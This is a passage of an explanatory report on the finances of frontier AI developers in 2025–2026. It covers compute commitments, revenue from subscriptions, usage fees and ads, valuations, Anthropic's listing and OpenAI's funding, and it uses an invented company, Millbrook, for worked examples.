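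### The cost of buying too little

Large compute commitments are easier to justify when smaller ones also carry risk. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could lose customers to competitors if it reserved too little compute, and might not have the revenue to pay for it if it reserved too much.

Millbrook, the invented developer, earns three dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute it uses to serve customers. Suppose it must decide today how much compute to reserve for the year after next, when customers will need either $10 million or $30 million of it a month. If it reserves $30 million and demand is low, it pays $20 million a month for idle chips. If it reserves $10 million and demand is high, it saves that $20 million but turns away $60 million of sales a month. The larger reservation looks like the better bet if the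 two outcomes are equally likely. But it is also the only choice that can bankrupt Millbrook, which would have to pay for idle chips but would owe nothing for lost sales.

Anthropic reserved too little compute for the third quarter, so it rented $5.0 billion of compute at higher short-term prices. If the same capacity had cost 12 percent less, Anthropic would have saved $600 million, enough to avoid its operating loss of $567 million. It expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, comes into service. If it does, some of the commitments will reduce Anthropic's existing costs.

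Anthropic's cash record also looks better than headlines about its losses suggest. Mowshowitz reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, so customers had paid for nearly everything it had spent. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has reserved.

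This record is good evidence that Anthropic's business can pay for itself while demand exceeds supply, but weaker evidence that it can do so in 2028. From October 2027, Anthropic's contracts require it to spend an average of more than six times as much each half-year as it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. It had a cash surplus in 2026 partly because the capacity it had reserved for later years was not yet available and payment for it was not yet due.

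Amodei also said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short. If the forecasts are sound, growth should fall below that scenario only about one time in ten. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts, and Amodei said this in December 2025, before Anthropic signed many of its present contracts. Anthropic may still meet that standard, because its revenue has also grown enormously since then, but the calculation above suggests that its margin is thinner than its reserves imply.

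### Which developers are under pressure

OpenAI is under the most immediate pressure, which comes from investors. It needs them to cover its losses before the March funding runs out, and it is asking them for more money while its sales are flat. It can reduce the amount it needs by cutting its compute plans where its contracts allow, but its forecast of $350 billion in revenue depends on that compute.

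Anthropic has enough money for several years and depends more on its customers. To meet its contracts, it must roughly double its revenue by late 2027 or start spending its reserves quickly. It could afford one year of slow sales, but not several.

Google and Meta are under less pressure because their other businesses pay for their AI work, although their AI teams still compete for money within each company. Google can also put its models into products people already use, such as search and smartphones, which is one reason Pejic expects Google and Anthropic to lead the industry.

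SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also depends on it for income. Anthropic's cloud contract pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, and SpaceX also has to pay for xAI's models. It could lose the contract income with three months' notice.

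## Can customers cover the cost?

Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all of its operating costs, while OpenAI's customers cover less than half. In 2025, customers of both companies covered a little over a third.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating costs ($ billion) | Share covered by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | more than 12.6 | under 37% |
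| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 43% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 96% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 97% |

OpenAI's 2025 figures come from audited accounts that Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites an operating loss of more than $8 billion for Anthropic in 2025. That implies higher costs than the $9.7 billion Epoch AI estimated from reports of the company's projections. Excluding share-based pay and donation charges, Anthropic's profit was 15 percent of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the second, Nolan reports.

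About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and the company has never sold advertising (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). OpenAI has a much larger consumer business and began selling advertising in 2026.

### Subscriptions and business seats

A subscriber pays a fixed price each month. Claude's basic paid plan costs $20, according to the investment firm InterCapital. OpenAI had over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to reports in February 2026. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's annualized revenue that March. The real figure depends on how many subscribers choose cheaper or more expensive plans.

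The cost of one more subscriber depends on how much that person uses the product. Someone who asks a few questions a week costs very little, while someone who runs coding agents all day can cost more than the subscription brings in, so developers set usage limits. Free users also add costs, and OpenAI has many of them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $8.0 billion on compute to run its models for users in 2025, of which only $4.5 billion went to serving paying users.

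Business seats are subscriptions that an employer buys for its staff, often at a negotiated price. They carry the same risk of heavy use. Peterson cites OpenAI research on companies that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025. By March 2026, the models were producing about four times as much text for them. A company whose number of seats and price per seat stayed the same would have paid nothing for the extra text, though the cost of producing each answer probably fell.

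Consumers can usually cancel at the end of the month. While they stay, the developer moves them to each new model by changing the default, so it keeps them as subscribers even as they stop using the old model. Businesses tend to leave more slowly because they have to test a replacement on their own work and adapt their systems to it.

### Payment by usage

Developers charge usage fees per token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. They publish their prices and give discounts to large customers.

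By Kahn's figures, answering customers' requests cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from about 88 cents a year earlier. These are averages, and the cost of serving one more customer can be quite different. If Anthropic has idle reserved compute, another customer adds almost no cost. If all its reserved compute is in use, as happened in the third quarter, Anthropic must rent more at short-term prices.

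Customers who pay by usage can also switch developers quickly. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from many developers and can switch between them by changing one line of text. They tracked weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share.

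Programmers switched models fastest, and a new model lost half its share of their usage in about nine weeks. The same decline took seven months for role-play, and the researchers found no decline for translation. OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch, and it has no large companies with negotiated contracts, so Anthropic's customers as a whole probably switch more slowly.

Customers can also leave a model without leaving its developer. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Its individual models declined like everyone else's, but it kept its place by releasing new ones. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a run of models that customers disliked while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he also mentions claims that usage falls in the summer.

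High bills can drive customers away too. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already cut back because of usage costs, and advises businesses to resist long contracts.

### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Advertisers buy them through an online system, and what they will pay depends on how many people they expect to reach and how many of those they expect to buy something. Adding an advertiser costs OpenAI little, because most of the cost is the compute used to answer the people who see the ads.

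ChatGPT's advertising business had an annual run-rate of $1 billion by the end of August, when OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 1 billion people a week. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, chief financial officer Sarah Friar put the run-rate at $3 billion after a peak on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), it had been $2 billion before the holiday season, so some of the increase may not last.

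Even $3 billion a year from advertising is less than $3 per weekly user, and less than the $3.5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for non-paying users in 2025, when it had fewer of them. Advertising may eventually pay for the free version of ChatGPT, but at its current size it contributes little to research.

Advertisers can stop buying whenever the ads fail to bring in sales. Several advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn in August that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The number of advertisers has grown since then, which suggests many think the ads are at least worth trying.

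### Services and shares in results

A developer can also charge for work done with its models. It might send engineers to build a system for a customer, or collect a fee only if the system achieves an agreed result. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers for this kind of work by the end of 2027. Each additional customer served this way takes skilled people's time, unlike answering another request with a model.

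Peterson describes how an AI developer could earn money from drug development. It could charge a pharmaceutical company for access to its model, take payments when a drug reaches agreed stages of testing, collect royalties on sales, or own part of the business. OpenAI's chief financial officer has proposed licensing and payment for results, and OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings.

These arrangements could bring in much more than usage fees if a product succeeds, and a partner can't easily leave halfway through a long contract. But the income may take years to arrive, and the developer may get only a small share of the profit because its partner controls the factories, sales network or regulatory expertise needed to sell the product. The public announcements Peterson examined did not give the financial terms.

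### What the cloud companies keep

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own cloud marketplaces, where business customers can add it to services they already buy. These marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That 48 percent was about $7.8 billion.

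Anthropic's fees to "channel partners", which sell its products or help customers use them, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). Its whole budget for sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025 was $120 million, so the fees in the first half of 2026 came to between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion.

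Anthropic has not said how much of this went to the cloud marketplaces. If all of it did, the marketplaces kept about 36 percent of the sales they handled. Their actual commission is probably lower, because consulting firms are channel partners too.

On these figures, Anthropic spent about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue on partner fees, slightly more than it spent answering requests. After both costs, it had roughly two thirds of its revenue left for research, staff and everything else. It pays the fees because partners bring in customers, and it would probably lose some of those sales if it sold everything directly.

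OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft under an agreement that runs through 2030 and caps the total, Peterson reports. Microsoft also supplies much of OpenAI's compute. Close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

### Cheap open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't stop other companies from selling access to it. Competition among those companies pushes the price toward the cost of the compute. A developer with a closed model has to offer something better to charge much more than that.

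Zhang and colleagues found that, on the benchmarks they used, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model roughly halved between early 2024 and May 2026. They also found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70 percent a year.

But developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. The price of capability fell because new models offered more capability for the same price, or the same capability for less. Price changes also explained almost none of the revenue share that frontier models lost, so on OpenRouter a closed model loses far more business to better models than to price cuts on older ones.

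Open-weight models would matter more if closed models stopped improving. In the researchers' simulation, each closed developer would then lose customers to open-weight models at a rate of about 41 percent a year. If the capability gap narrowed by as much again as it did during the study, the rate would be about 66 percent. A developer therefore could not stop spending on research and rely on revenue from its existing models for long.

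Rivals' prices may matter more outside OpenRouter. Nolan suggests they may be one reason for the price cuts and discounts that held back Anthropic's growth in the third quarter.

### Does a model earn back its cost?

Zhang and colleagues estimated the lifetime revenue of ten closed models by dividing each developer's reported revenue among its models in proportion to their sales on OpenRouter. They assumed that 60% of revenue remained after the cost of serving customers, and compared this remainder with the estimated cost of each model's final training run. For the median model, this remainder was 2.6 times the cost of the final run, and the range was 0.1 to 28 times.

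The researchers also found that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year. A return of 2.6 times is far too little to cover that research compute.

Suppose Millbrook has grown and now releases three models a year, each with a final run that costs $10 million. At the ratio Zhang and colleagues found, its research compute costs at least $300 million. If each model earns 2.6 times the cost of its final run, the three bring in $78 million, about a quarter of that $300 million. If one of them instead earns 28 times its cost, the total is $332 million, which covers the $300 million with $32 million left over.

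So a developer can lose money on most of its models and still do well if it has an occasional big success. We can't tell from the median of 2.6 whether a company as a whole breaks even, because the total depends heavily on its best models.

Company accounts are more direct evidence. The study's figures imply that in 2025 OpenAI had about $3.6 billion of revenue left after paying for the compute used to serve users, while its research compute cost $8.3 billion. Anthropic had about $1.6 billion left, and its research compute cost $4.1 billion. At each company, the remaining revenue covered about two fifths of research compute, before any staff pay. OpenAI could have covered about 86 percent by serving only paying users, but it would have lost a way to attract new subscribers.

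This comparison may be too harsh, because much of one year's research goes into models that earn money the next year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $11 billion left after serving customers and paying its partners, more than twice its research compute bill for all of 2025. By this measure, the 2025 research paid for itself within six months, although Anthropic also spent more on research in early 2026 to develop and improve the models it was selling.

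That payback depended on revenue growing much faster than compute spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, while its compute spending nearly quadrupled. If revenue had grown only as fast as compute spending, it would have been about $4.5 billion, half of the compute bill alone.

Developers also have little time to earn back what they spend on a model. To recover its development cost, a model's annualized revenue needs to reach about 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost within roughly a month of launch, according to Zhang and colleagues. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, that means around $3 billion a year. Developers typically announce that they will retire a model 11 months after its release, and by then it has already made 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

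The researchers caution that most of the training costs are low-confidence estimates and that OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than others. They also argue that a single model is the wrong unit for judging an investment, because developers often build several models on the same base and carry data and methods over to the next generation. They estimate that this carried-over capability loses 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for an individual model. No developer reveals how it splits research spending between the two, so outsiders can't calculate the full return.

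### What each kind of sale rewards

Customers' payments also give developers reasons to make their products safer or less safe. Most claims about these incentives rest on reasoning about how the payments work, and data support only a few of them.

A developer that sells ads earns more when people see more of them, so it has a reason to keep people in conversation longer. A chatbot that flatters its users or encourages them to depend on it could be more profitable than one that suggests they talk to a friend. OpenAI promised in January 2026 that it would not optimize ChatGPT for time spent and that ads would not influence its answers. Outsiders would need to see how OpenAI trains and tests the product to check these promises. The temptation is probably modest while advertising equals about 6 percent of OpenAI's run-rate revenue, but it would grow if OpenAI depended more on ads.

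When customers pay by subscription, the more time they spend using the product, the more it costs the developer. The most profitable subscriber uses the product just enough to keep paying. This gives the developer less reason to prolong conversations, but it also gives them a reason to save on compute, for example by running fewer safety checks on each answer. Subscribers who dislike refusals can also cancel, and the people a refusal protects may not be customers.

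A developer that charges by usage loses income every time it blocks a request or closes an account, and earns more when customers let agents work for hours without supervision. It could also earn more by making its models wordier, but customers watch their bills, and the cutbacks that Forrester reports are evidence that this limits how much wordier a developer can make them.

Business customers have good reasons to pay for reliability. A bank that uses an AI model to process loans wants it to follow instructions, protect data and make few mistakes. Mowshowitz lists data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the company's difficulties in the third quarter, which is some evidence that such concerns affect sales. But the bank has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop somebody else from using the same model to design a weapon. The OpenRouter data don't show how much customers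 value either kind of safety, because the study measured capability, price and speed but not safety.

Payment for results could make a developer more careful, because it would earn nothing when its system failed. It could also encourage the developer to be careless about anything the contract doesn't cover. For example, a developer that owned part of a drug company would profit from a faster approval, and might be less willing to restrict a model that the company relied on.

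The depreciation study provides stronger evidence about delay. Models lose revenue share mainly because rivals release better ones, and rivals keep doing so while a developer holds a finished model back for more tests. If the pattern on OpenRouter held, a frontier model released 12 weeks late would start with about half the share it could have had. The developer would lose less if it used the time to improve the model, if its customers were slow to switch, or if its rivals also waited.

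## What do shareholders put in, and what must they get back?

OpenAI's shareholders pay the costs that its customers don't cover. Anthropic's shareholders have mostly funded future costs, since it had spent little of the money it raised before its listing. A developer that spends everything it earns pays no dividends, so for years its shareholders can profit only by selling their shares for more than they paid.

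### Private rounds

In a private funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a few investors at a negotiated price. Existing shareholders then own a smaller fraction of the company. The company can use the cash to cover losses or buy compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money at rapidly rising valuations in 2025 and 2026. Peterson lists the main rounds up to May 2026, and *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports OpenAI's most recent one.

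| Date | Company | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion announced | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion completed | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion raised | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion committed | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion raised | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion secured, of $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
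| November 2026 | Anthropic | $117.6 billion from its listing and a private sale to suppliers | about $1.5 trillion |

Some of these sums are promises. Investors had committed OpenAI's $122 billion by March, but some of them pay in installments. The Japanese investment group SoftBank, for example, agreed in February to invest $30 billion and made its third payment on October 1. Adding up the rounds can also double-count money, because Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised.

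Investors can attach conditions to the money they promise. SoftBank could have cut OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its for-profit business by the end of that year.

Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. The most common is the right to be repaid first if someone buys the company. Suppose investors pay Millbrook $50 million for a tenth of the company in preferred shares, at a valuation of $500 million. If the company later sells for $100 million, the investors get their $50 million back and the other shareholders split the remaining $50 million. With ordinary shares, the investors would have received a tenth of the price, or $10 million.

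Investors who buy preferred shares are therefore paying partly for protection. Peterson warns that headline valuations, which apply the preferred price to every share, can overstate what the whole company is worth.

A higher valuation also makes existing shareholders richer on paper without giving the developer any money. Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

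### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 brought in almost as much as the $141 billion it had raised in its whole history until then.

In the public offering, Anthropic sold 1.103 billion new shares at $83 each, and existing shareholders sold another 23.6 million. The $93.5 billion total includes 147 million shares that the banks managing the sale had an option to buy. Some press accounts leave these shares out. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) therefore gives $81 billion for the public offering, and Pejic gives $107 billion for the public offering and the private sale together.

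The $83 price was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That valuation was still at the bottom of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range that Nolan (2026) had reported in October in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The lower valuation cost Anthropic's earlier shareholders fairly little, because the company sold about 8 percent of itself to raise $117.6 billion and would have sold about 6 percent at $2 trillion.

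Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, even though US stock indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to about $82 the next week and rose above $110 on December 1, partly because the company had joined a major stock index. At $110, Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, but the gain went to its shareholders, and the company would benefit only if it sold more shares.

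OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the company's listing to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

Until then it depends on private investors. In September it asked them for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when too few were interested. It has given investors more time to commit the remaining $9 billion.

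### Losses that cost no cash

Anthropic lost about $42 billion in 2025 and $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of each loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

Suppose investors lend Millbrook $10 million on a note they can exchange for a million shares. At $10 a share, the note is worth $10 million. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $50 million, and Millbrook records the $40 million increase as a loss. If it also made an operating profit of $30 million that year, it reports an overall loss of $10 million, although it has paid the noteholders nothing and its shares are worth five times as much.

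Millbrook's other shareholders do bear a cost, because their fraction of the company shrinks when the noteholders convert and receive $50 million of shares for their $10 million. The accounting charges then stop, because the note no longer exists.

Anthropic's charges grew as its valuation rose. Peterson reports that a noncash financing charge made up roughly $34 billion of the 2025 loss. Nolan reports that the increased value of the notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss in the first half of 2026. The rest of the loss was about $8 billion in each period. In 2025, that was close to Anthropic's operating loss. In the first half of 2026, the operating loss was $693 million, so most of the rest must have come from other charges outside operations.

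### The revenue behind the price

Investors who bought at these valuations need the companies to become much larger. Peterson calculated how much larger by starting with the price and working backward to the annual revenue that would justify it in ten years' time. The formula is:

λP = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / ((r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰)

The sum (Σ) adds up years 1 to 10, and the last term covers every year after that.

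| Symbol | Meaning | Value for OpenAI in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of the whole company in the funding round | $852 billion |
| λ | Fraction of that price that the business must justify | 1 |
| R₀ | Annual revenue at the start | $24 billion |
| Rₜ | Revenue in year t, growing by the same percentage each year from R₀ to R₁₀ | calculated |
| R₁₀ | Revenue in year ten | the unknown |
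| mₜ | Cash margin in year t, or free cash flow per dollar of revenue | rises evenly from −10% at the start to 25% in year ten |
| r | Discount rate, the yearly return investors require | 15% |
| g | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| q | Fraction of the value after year ten to count | 1 |

The discount rate reflects investors' preference for money now over money later. At 15 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 25 cents today.

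With these assumptions, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten, which means growing by 49 percent a year for a decade. Some of the years on that path look like this:

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Cash margin | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Value today ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | −6.5% | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 178 | 7.5% | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,321 | 25% | 330 | 82 |
| All years after 10 | growing 2% a year | 25% | growing 2% a year | 640 |

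The $640 billion in the last row is the terminal value. Free cash flow of $330 billion in year ten grows by 2 percent to $337 billion in year eleven, and keeps growing at that rate. At the end of year ten, an investor who requires 15 percent a year would pay $337 billion divided by 0.13 (the 15 percent return minus the 2 percent growth), or about $2.59 trillion, for that income. Dividing by 1.15¹⁰, or about 4.05, gives its value today, $640 billion.

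That is 75 percent of the $852 billion price. The first five years together contribute only about $6 billion. An investor who pays this price is therefore relying mostly on what OpenAI will earn after 2036.

At a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion of revenue in the main case. Peterson also tried an easier case, with a 10 percent discount rate and a margin that reaches 40 percent. OpenAI then needs $347 billion and Anthropic $386 billion. The lower discount rate has the larger effect, reducing OpenAI's requirement to $571 billion on its own, compared with $797 billion for the higher margin alone. Even more of the value comes from the distant future in the easier case, with about 80 percent of OpenAI's coming after year ten.

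A 40 percent margin would be unusually good, but a successful business could probably reach 25 percent. ServiceNow, a strong software company, had about 35 cents of cash left from each dollar of revenue in its 2025 financial year, and the consulting firm Accenture had about 16 cents. These are simpler measures than the margin in the formula, so the comparison is rough.

To see whether customers could spend this much, Peterson supposed that people and businesses would spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 56 percent of it in the main case and 15 percent in the easier one. They would have to share the total with the companies that build products on their models. If 60 percent of the spending went to model developers, for example, the two companies would need 93 percent of that share in the main case. If total spending were only $2 trillion,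 the main case would be impossible.

Anthropic's listing price, which values it at $1.5 trillion, raises the revenue requirement. Judging by Peterson's results for valuations of $965 billion and $2 trillion, the company would need about $2.3 trillion of revenue in the main case and $610 billion in the easier one. Shareholders also have a claim on Anthropic's reserves, which were about $249 billion after the share sales. If that cash counts toward the price and any debts are ignored, the business itself has to be worth only about $1.25 trillion, and the requirements fall to roughly $1.9 trillion and $510 billion.

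PitchBook (2026), a firm that studies private markets, thought Anthropic would need large revenue much sooner. Before the company published its accounts, PitchBook calculated that the $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. In Peterson's main case, Anthropic's revenue is only about $186 billion four years after the May round.

PitchBook also required a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. Anthropic seems to have exceeded that, since answering requests and paying sales partners took about a third of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But gross margin excludes research costs, which the cash margin in Peterson's formula has to cover.

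### What the calculation leaves out

The $1.32 trillion is not a forecast or a measure of what OpenAI's investors believed when they bought their shares. Some may have expected a small chance of enormous success. If OpenAI had a one in four chance of being worth $3.4 trillion today and was otherwise worthless, $852 billion would be a fair price, even though investors would probably lose everything. A high discount rate allows for some of this risk, but the formula models only one outcome.

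Investors may also expect income from advertising, drug royalties or shares in other businesses, which the market-share comparison excludes. Investors who sell compute to the developers can profit from those sales as well as from their shares, so they may pay more for the shares than other investors would.

The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Counting only half the terminal value raises OpenAI's requirement to $2.17 trillion. The main case also assumes that OpenAI generates $15 billion of cash over the first five years, but OpenAI itself projected a deficit of $278 billion for 2026 through 2030. Spreading that deficit evenly over the first five years raises the requirement to $1.63 trillion.

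Faster early growth helps much less. According to a Reuters report that Peterson cites, Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. That is well ahead of the path in the main case, but doubling both companies' starting revenue lowers what they need in year ten by only 2 to 3 percent.

The formula can also roughly estimate the cost of a delay. If OpenAI's whole path started three months later and nothing else changed, its value would fall by about 3.4 percent, or $29 billion. If the delay instead permanently cost it a tenth of its revenue, its value would fall by 10 percent, or $85 billion. Shareholders who value the company this way should worry much more about losing customers for good than about a late release. That worry could also make them cautious, because a serious accident could drive customers away permanently.

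### What disappointed shareholders can do

Shareholders have the most influence when a developer needs more of their money, because they can refuse to provide it. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI in October 2026, during a fall in AI shares. Landymore adds that investors were frustrated by how little they could learn about OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was spending.

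Existing shareholders find it harder to refuse a new funding round, because its failure would reduce the value of the shares they already own. One financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of OpenAI's existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

Investors can also insist on a lower price. For OpenAI, the direct cost has been small so far. To raise $20 billion, it must sell about 1.6 percent of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, compared with 1.4 percent at $1.4 trillion. The indirect costs can be larger, because employees' shares lose value and other investors may take the lower price as a warning.

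These problems are worse in a down round, when a company sells shares for less than in its previous round. Early investors' preferred shares often entitle them to extra shares if that happens, which reduces everyone else's percentage of the company. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is still well above its March valuation of $852 billion, but Pejic calls its position a "down-round trap" because he expects a listing to value it much lower.

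A shareholder in a private company who wants to sell usually has to find a buyer and often needs the company's permission. Once the company is listed, shareholders can sell on any trading day, although early investors typically agree to wait some months. The buyer pays the seller, so a sale takes no cash out of the company. When Anthropic's shares fell from $97 to $82, the company could still pay the same bills. A long fall would hurt it more, by making shares less useful for paying staff and raising money.

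Finally, shareholders can sue, and a listing makes this easier. American law lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue for compensation if the prospectus misled them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so shareholders can sue if they think its directors failed to balance profit with the company's public purpose. In a private company, shareholders who bring such a suit must own at least 2 percent of the shares, or about $19 billion worth at Anthropic's May valuation. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. Winning is much harder, because courts rarely overrule well-informed directors who have no personal interest in a decision.

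A listing therefore gives shareholders more ways to react to a decision they dislike, and the share price shows their reaction immediately. But Anthropic's listing gave it enough money to ignore shareholders for a while, and its founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. OpenAI's investors can't sell as easily, but OpenAI needs their money much sooner than Anthropic needs money from its shareholders.

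### Developers without a product

Some investors have funded AI research for years without expecting sales. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion in April 2025, when it was valued at $32 billion. It had released no product by the end of 2025.

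Peterson's formula doesn't work for such a company, because growth can't be calculated as a percentage of zero revenue. But the same reasoning gives a rough idea of what its investors need. Suppose the company neither makes nor uses cash for ten years, and investors require 15 percent a year. To justify $32 billion, it would need free cash flow of about $17 billion in year eleven, growing by 2 percent a year after that. With a 25 percent margin, it would need about $67 billion of revenue in year eleven, close to Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it raised more money in the meantime, it would need more revenue.

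A company without customers can delay its work without losing sales or subscribers to rivals. It also spends nothing on serving customers, so it can put more of its money into research. But $3 billion would have paid for only about nine months of Anthropic's research compute in 2025. Safe Superintelligence can make its money last by running fewer and smaller experiments, but it may then fall behind developers that have revenue.

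If the money runs out, the company has to persuade investors again without any sales to show them, so they have to judge it mainly by its research and staff. Staff can leave, as co-founder Daniel Gross did in 2025 when he joined Meta.

Other developers started selling much sooner. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and released Claude in 2023. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had a product and released its first that October. Sutskever said in November 2025 that Safe Superintelligence might release something earlier than planned if superintelligence took longer than expected or if it seemed valuable for people to see powerful AI in use.

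## What happens when suppliers and lenders provide the money?

Developers spend most of their money on chips and cloud capacity, so a chip or cloud company that invests in a developer can expect much of the money to come back as sales. Suppliers also lend to developers, lease equipment to them and guarantee loans from banks and investment funds. Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, has agreed to do all three for Anthropic.

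### One dollar, out and back

Suppose a chip company buys $1 of new shares in Millbrook, the invented developer. Millbrook spends the dollar on that company's chips, which cost 40 cents to make. The chip company has its dollar back and reports $1 of revenue and 60 cents of gross profit, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. Overall, it has spent 40 cents in cash and owns some Millbrook shares.

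If Millbrook's customers later pay $3 to use a model that runs on those chips, the purchase made sense and the chip company only helped it happen sooner. If those customers never appear, the shares become worthless, and the chip company will have given away chips on which it had already reported a profit.

Suppliers in most industries finance their customers to some extent. In ordinary trade credit, a supplier delivers today and lets the buyer pay in, say, 60 days. Such credit is not much evidence of strong or weak demand, because the buyer would have bought the goods anyway and can pay from its own sales. But if the buyer could not have bought without the supplier's financing and has no other way to pay, the financing makes demand look stronger than it is. The supplier's revenue then grows because the supplier is investing more, and its shareholders may mistake that growth for growing public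 demand for AI.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) recounts. It is now a major shareholder as well as OpenAI's main cloud supplier. The two companies changed their agreement in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) published the main terms:

- OpenAI's capped revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, however far its technology advances. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
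- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but its license is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. It still has to launch them first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

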